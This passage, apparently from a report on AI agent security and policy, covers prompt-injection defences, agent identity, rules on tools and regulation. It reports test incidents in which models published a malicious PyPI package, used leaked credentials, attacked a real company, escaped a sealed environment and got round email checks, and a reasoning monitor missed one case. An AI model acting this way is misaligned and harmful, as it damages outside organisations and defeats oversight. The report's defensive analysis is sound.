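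A low attack success rate means little by itself, because an agent that does nothing is never hijacked. *MetaPermit* (2026), another study of access control, therefore counts only cases where the agent stays secure and finishes the user's task. *APPA* (2026) uses a similar count to test a design that tracks where data came from but helps the agent recover after a blocked step. When prompts encouraged agents to follow planted instructions, agents using APPA finished 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for a version of FIDES, a rival design.

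### Models that left the test

In four incidents in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests.

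Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents to come to light. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. The model created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into more of its systems.

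Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but attacked it anyway because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it realised the company was real.

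Anthropic later restarted the models from points partway through these runs and gave them different evidence. Clearer signs that the network was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued in the reruns. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

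Anthropic thinks that a clear list of permitted systems in the prompt, which its original prompts lacked, would probably have kept the models off the internet, but the effect of wording varied from model to model. The prompt's false statement about internet access also did some harm, because it gave the models a reason to dismiss what they saw. A firewall that blocks outside connections works whatever the model believes, and Anthropic concluded that real isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

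Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in its released models, and later checked which safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had concluded that the environment was simulated, and the monitor, relying on that reasoning, concluded the same. A check outside the prompt can still fail if it relies on the model's own account of events.

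In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because their reasoning was biased towards continuing and they acted recklessly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

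Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

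*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends limits that do not depend on the model's cooperation. It advises developers to restrict an agent to a list of approved network addresses where possible, send its traffic through a monitored gateway, and be able to shut it down quickly. It also advises them to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

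### What the receiving service can do

PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, without information from Anthropic or Irregular. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

Registration checks slowed Mythos 5 down but did not stop it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the first email services it tried required a phone number. It tried and failed to find money to pay for one, then found a free email provider that had weaker checks and that PyPI had not blocked.

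Rate limits have a similar weakness. Suppose a mail service lets each new account send 50 messages a day. A fraudster with 5,000 targets needs

5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 account-days

which means one account for 100 days or 100 accounts for one day. The limit is only as strong as the controls on opening accounts. It hardly affects a spy who needs one successful login.

### When the operator is the attacker

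Permissions in the orchestration code protect an honest user's agent from hijacking, but a malicious operator can delete them, just like an approval window.

*AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against hijacking, is meant to block tool calls that result from outside text rather than from the user's request. In one test with GPT-4.1 mini, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 94.25% to 38.50%. The rate stayed that high mainly because, in many of the test cases, the user had asked for the harmful action. AttriGuard allows those actions by design, since a hijacking defence has to treat the user's requests as legitimate.

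Only the model provider, the tool operator and the target can act against a malicious operator. Suppose each of them independently stops 80% of attempts. The share that gets through is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

or between two and three of 300 targets. An operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware removes the provider, and the share rises to 4%, or 12 targets. If the operator also writes their own tools, only the target's defences are left, and 20% of attempts succeed, or 60 targets.

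Real defences are not independent. A stolen customer credential can look genuine to both the tool operator and the target, so the true share of attempts that succeed could be much higher. The 80% figure is also invented, and a small business with unpatched software may stop far fewer attempts. Still, the example shows why providers' safeguards are valuable though incomplete, and why they cannot replace security at the target.

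### Identity for agents

NIST and South support delegation, which gives an agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to its user's identity. A bank could then allow a customer to make a payment but refuse her agent, or block one faulty agent without locking her out.

An identifier is useful only if services can check who issued it and whether the issuer has cancelled it. The OpenID Foundation traces many current risks to failures of this kind, including improvised lists of trusted agents, unsigned descriptions and weak ways to withdraw access, and better encryption would not fix them.

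Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that an identity layer will let a website identify who is making a request but not decide whether to allow it. Ana could still send her false invoices through a registered agent. Identity is more useful after the misuse, when a service wants to ban the agent or an investigator wants to trace it.

Identifying agents can also reduce their users' privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what an agent's identity reveals about the person behind it. If Ana's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a recruitment site, they can combine their records of her. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asks whether an agent's identity data should last for one task or stay fixed. Short-lived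 identifiers would protect Ana's privacy, but they would also let a banned spammer return under a new one.

A trusted issuer could reduce the conflict by vouching for short-lived identifiers and keeping the link to the real person private unless someone reports abuse. The issuer would hold the sensitive records and decide who gets an identifier. If large websites accepted agents only from a few issuers, people who build their own agents would need permission from one of those issuers to use much of the web. Criminals could avoid the system by automating an ordinary browser and logging in with a stolen password, so most of the burden would fall on honest users.

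### Monitoring public tools

Monitoring public agent tools, as Stein proposes, raises fewer privacy concerns than recording what each person's agent does, because counts of published tools and downloads reveal much less.

The case for open access is stronger if a government licenses tools instead of only counting them. Security testers use password-guessing tools to find weak accounts, and volunteers with no company behind them publish many useful connectors. A licence requirement would burden both groups, while a criminal could avoid it by copying an existing tool or having a coding agent write one. Monitoring seems worth the modest effort, but the evidence for restricting publication is weak.

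### What was binding in December 2026

NIST has done much of the public work on standards for agents in the United States. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to develop standards and guidance, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST also planned sessions to hear from finance, health care and education, according to the law firm Pillsbury. On 27 October, it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on how agents prove their identity and permissions.

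None of this creates a legal duty for a private company that deploys an agent or runs a tool. NIST's guidance, including the guidance on protecting access tokens that it completed in September (NIST, 2026), becomes binding only when a law, a government agency or a contract requires it. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the token guidance as recommendations for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and withdrawing tokens. MCP's requirements bind only developers who want to comply with the protocol.

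The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary too. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The definition excludes operator misuse and hijacking, although limits on network access would help against hijacking.

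Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but they are not binding, so a company can ignore both. Victims may then have no other way to learn that they were affected, as Anthropic's incidents showed.

General laws apply to people who use agents. Fraud is illegal whether a person or an agent writes the false invoice, and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to secure the personal data they handle, including data they give to an agent. These laws let a court punish an operator or a careless company after harm has occurred. They do not specifically require a deployer to put an approval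 step before a new payment, or a tool operator to check who is calling the tool.
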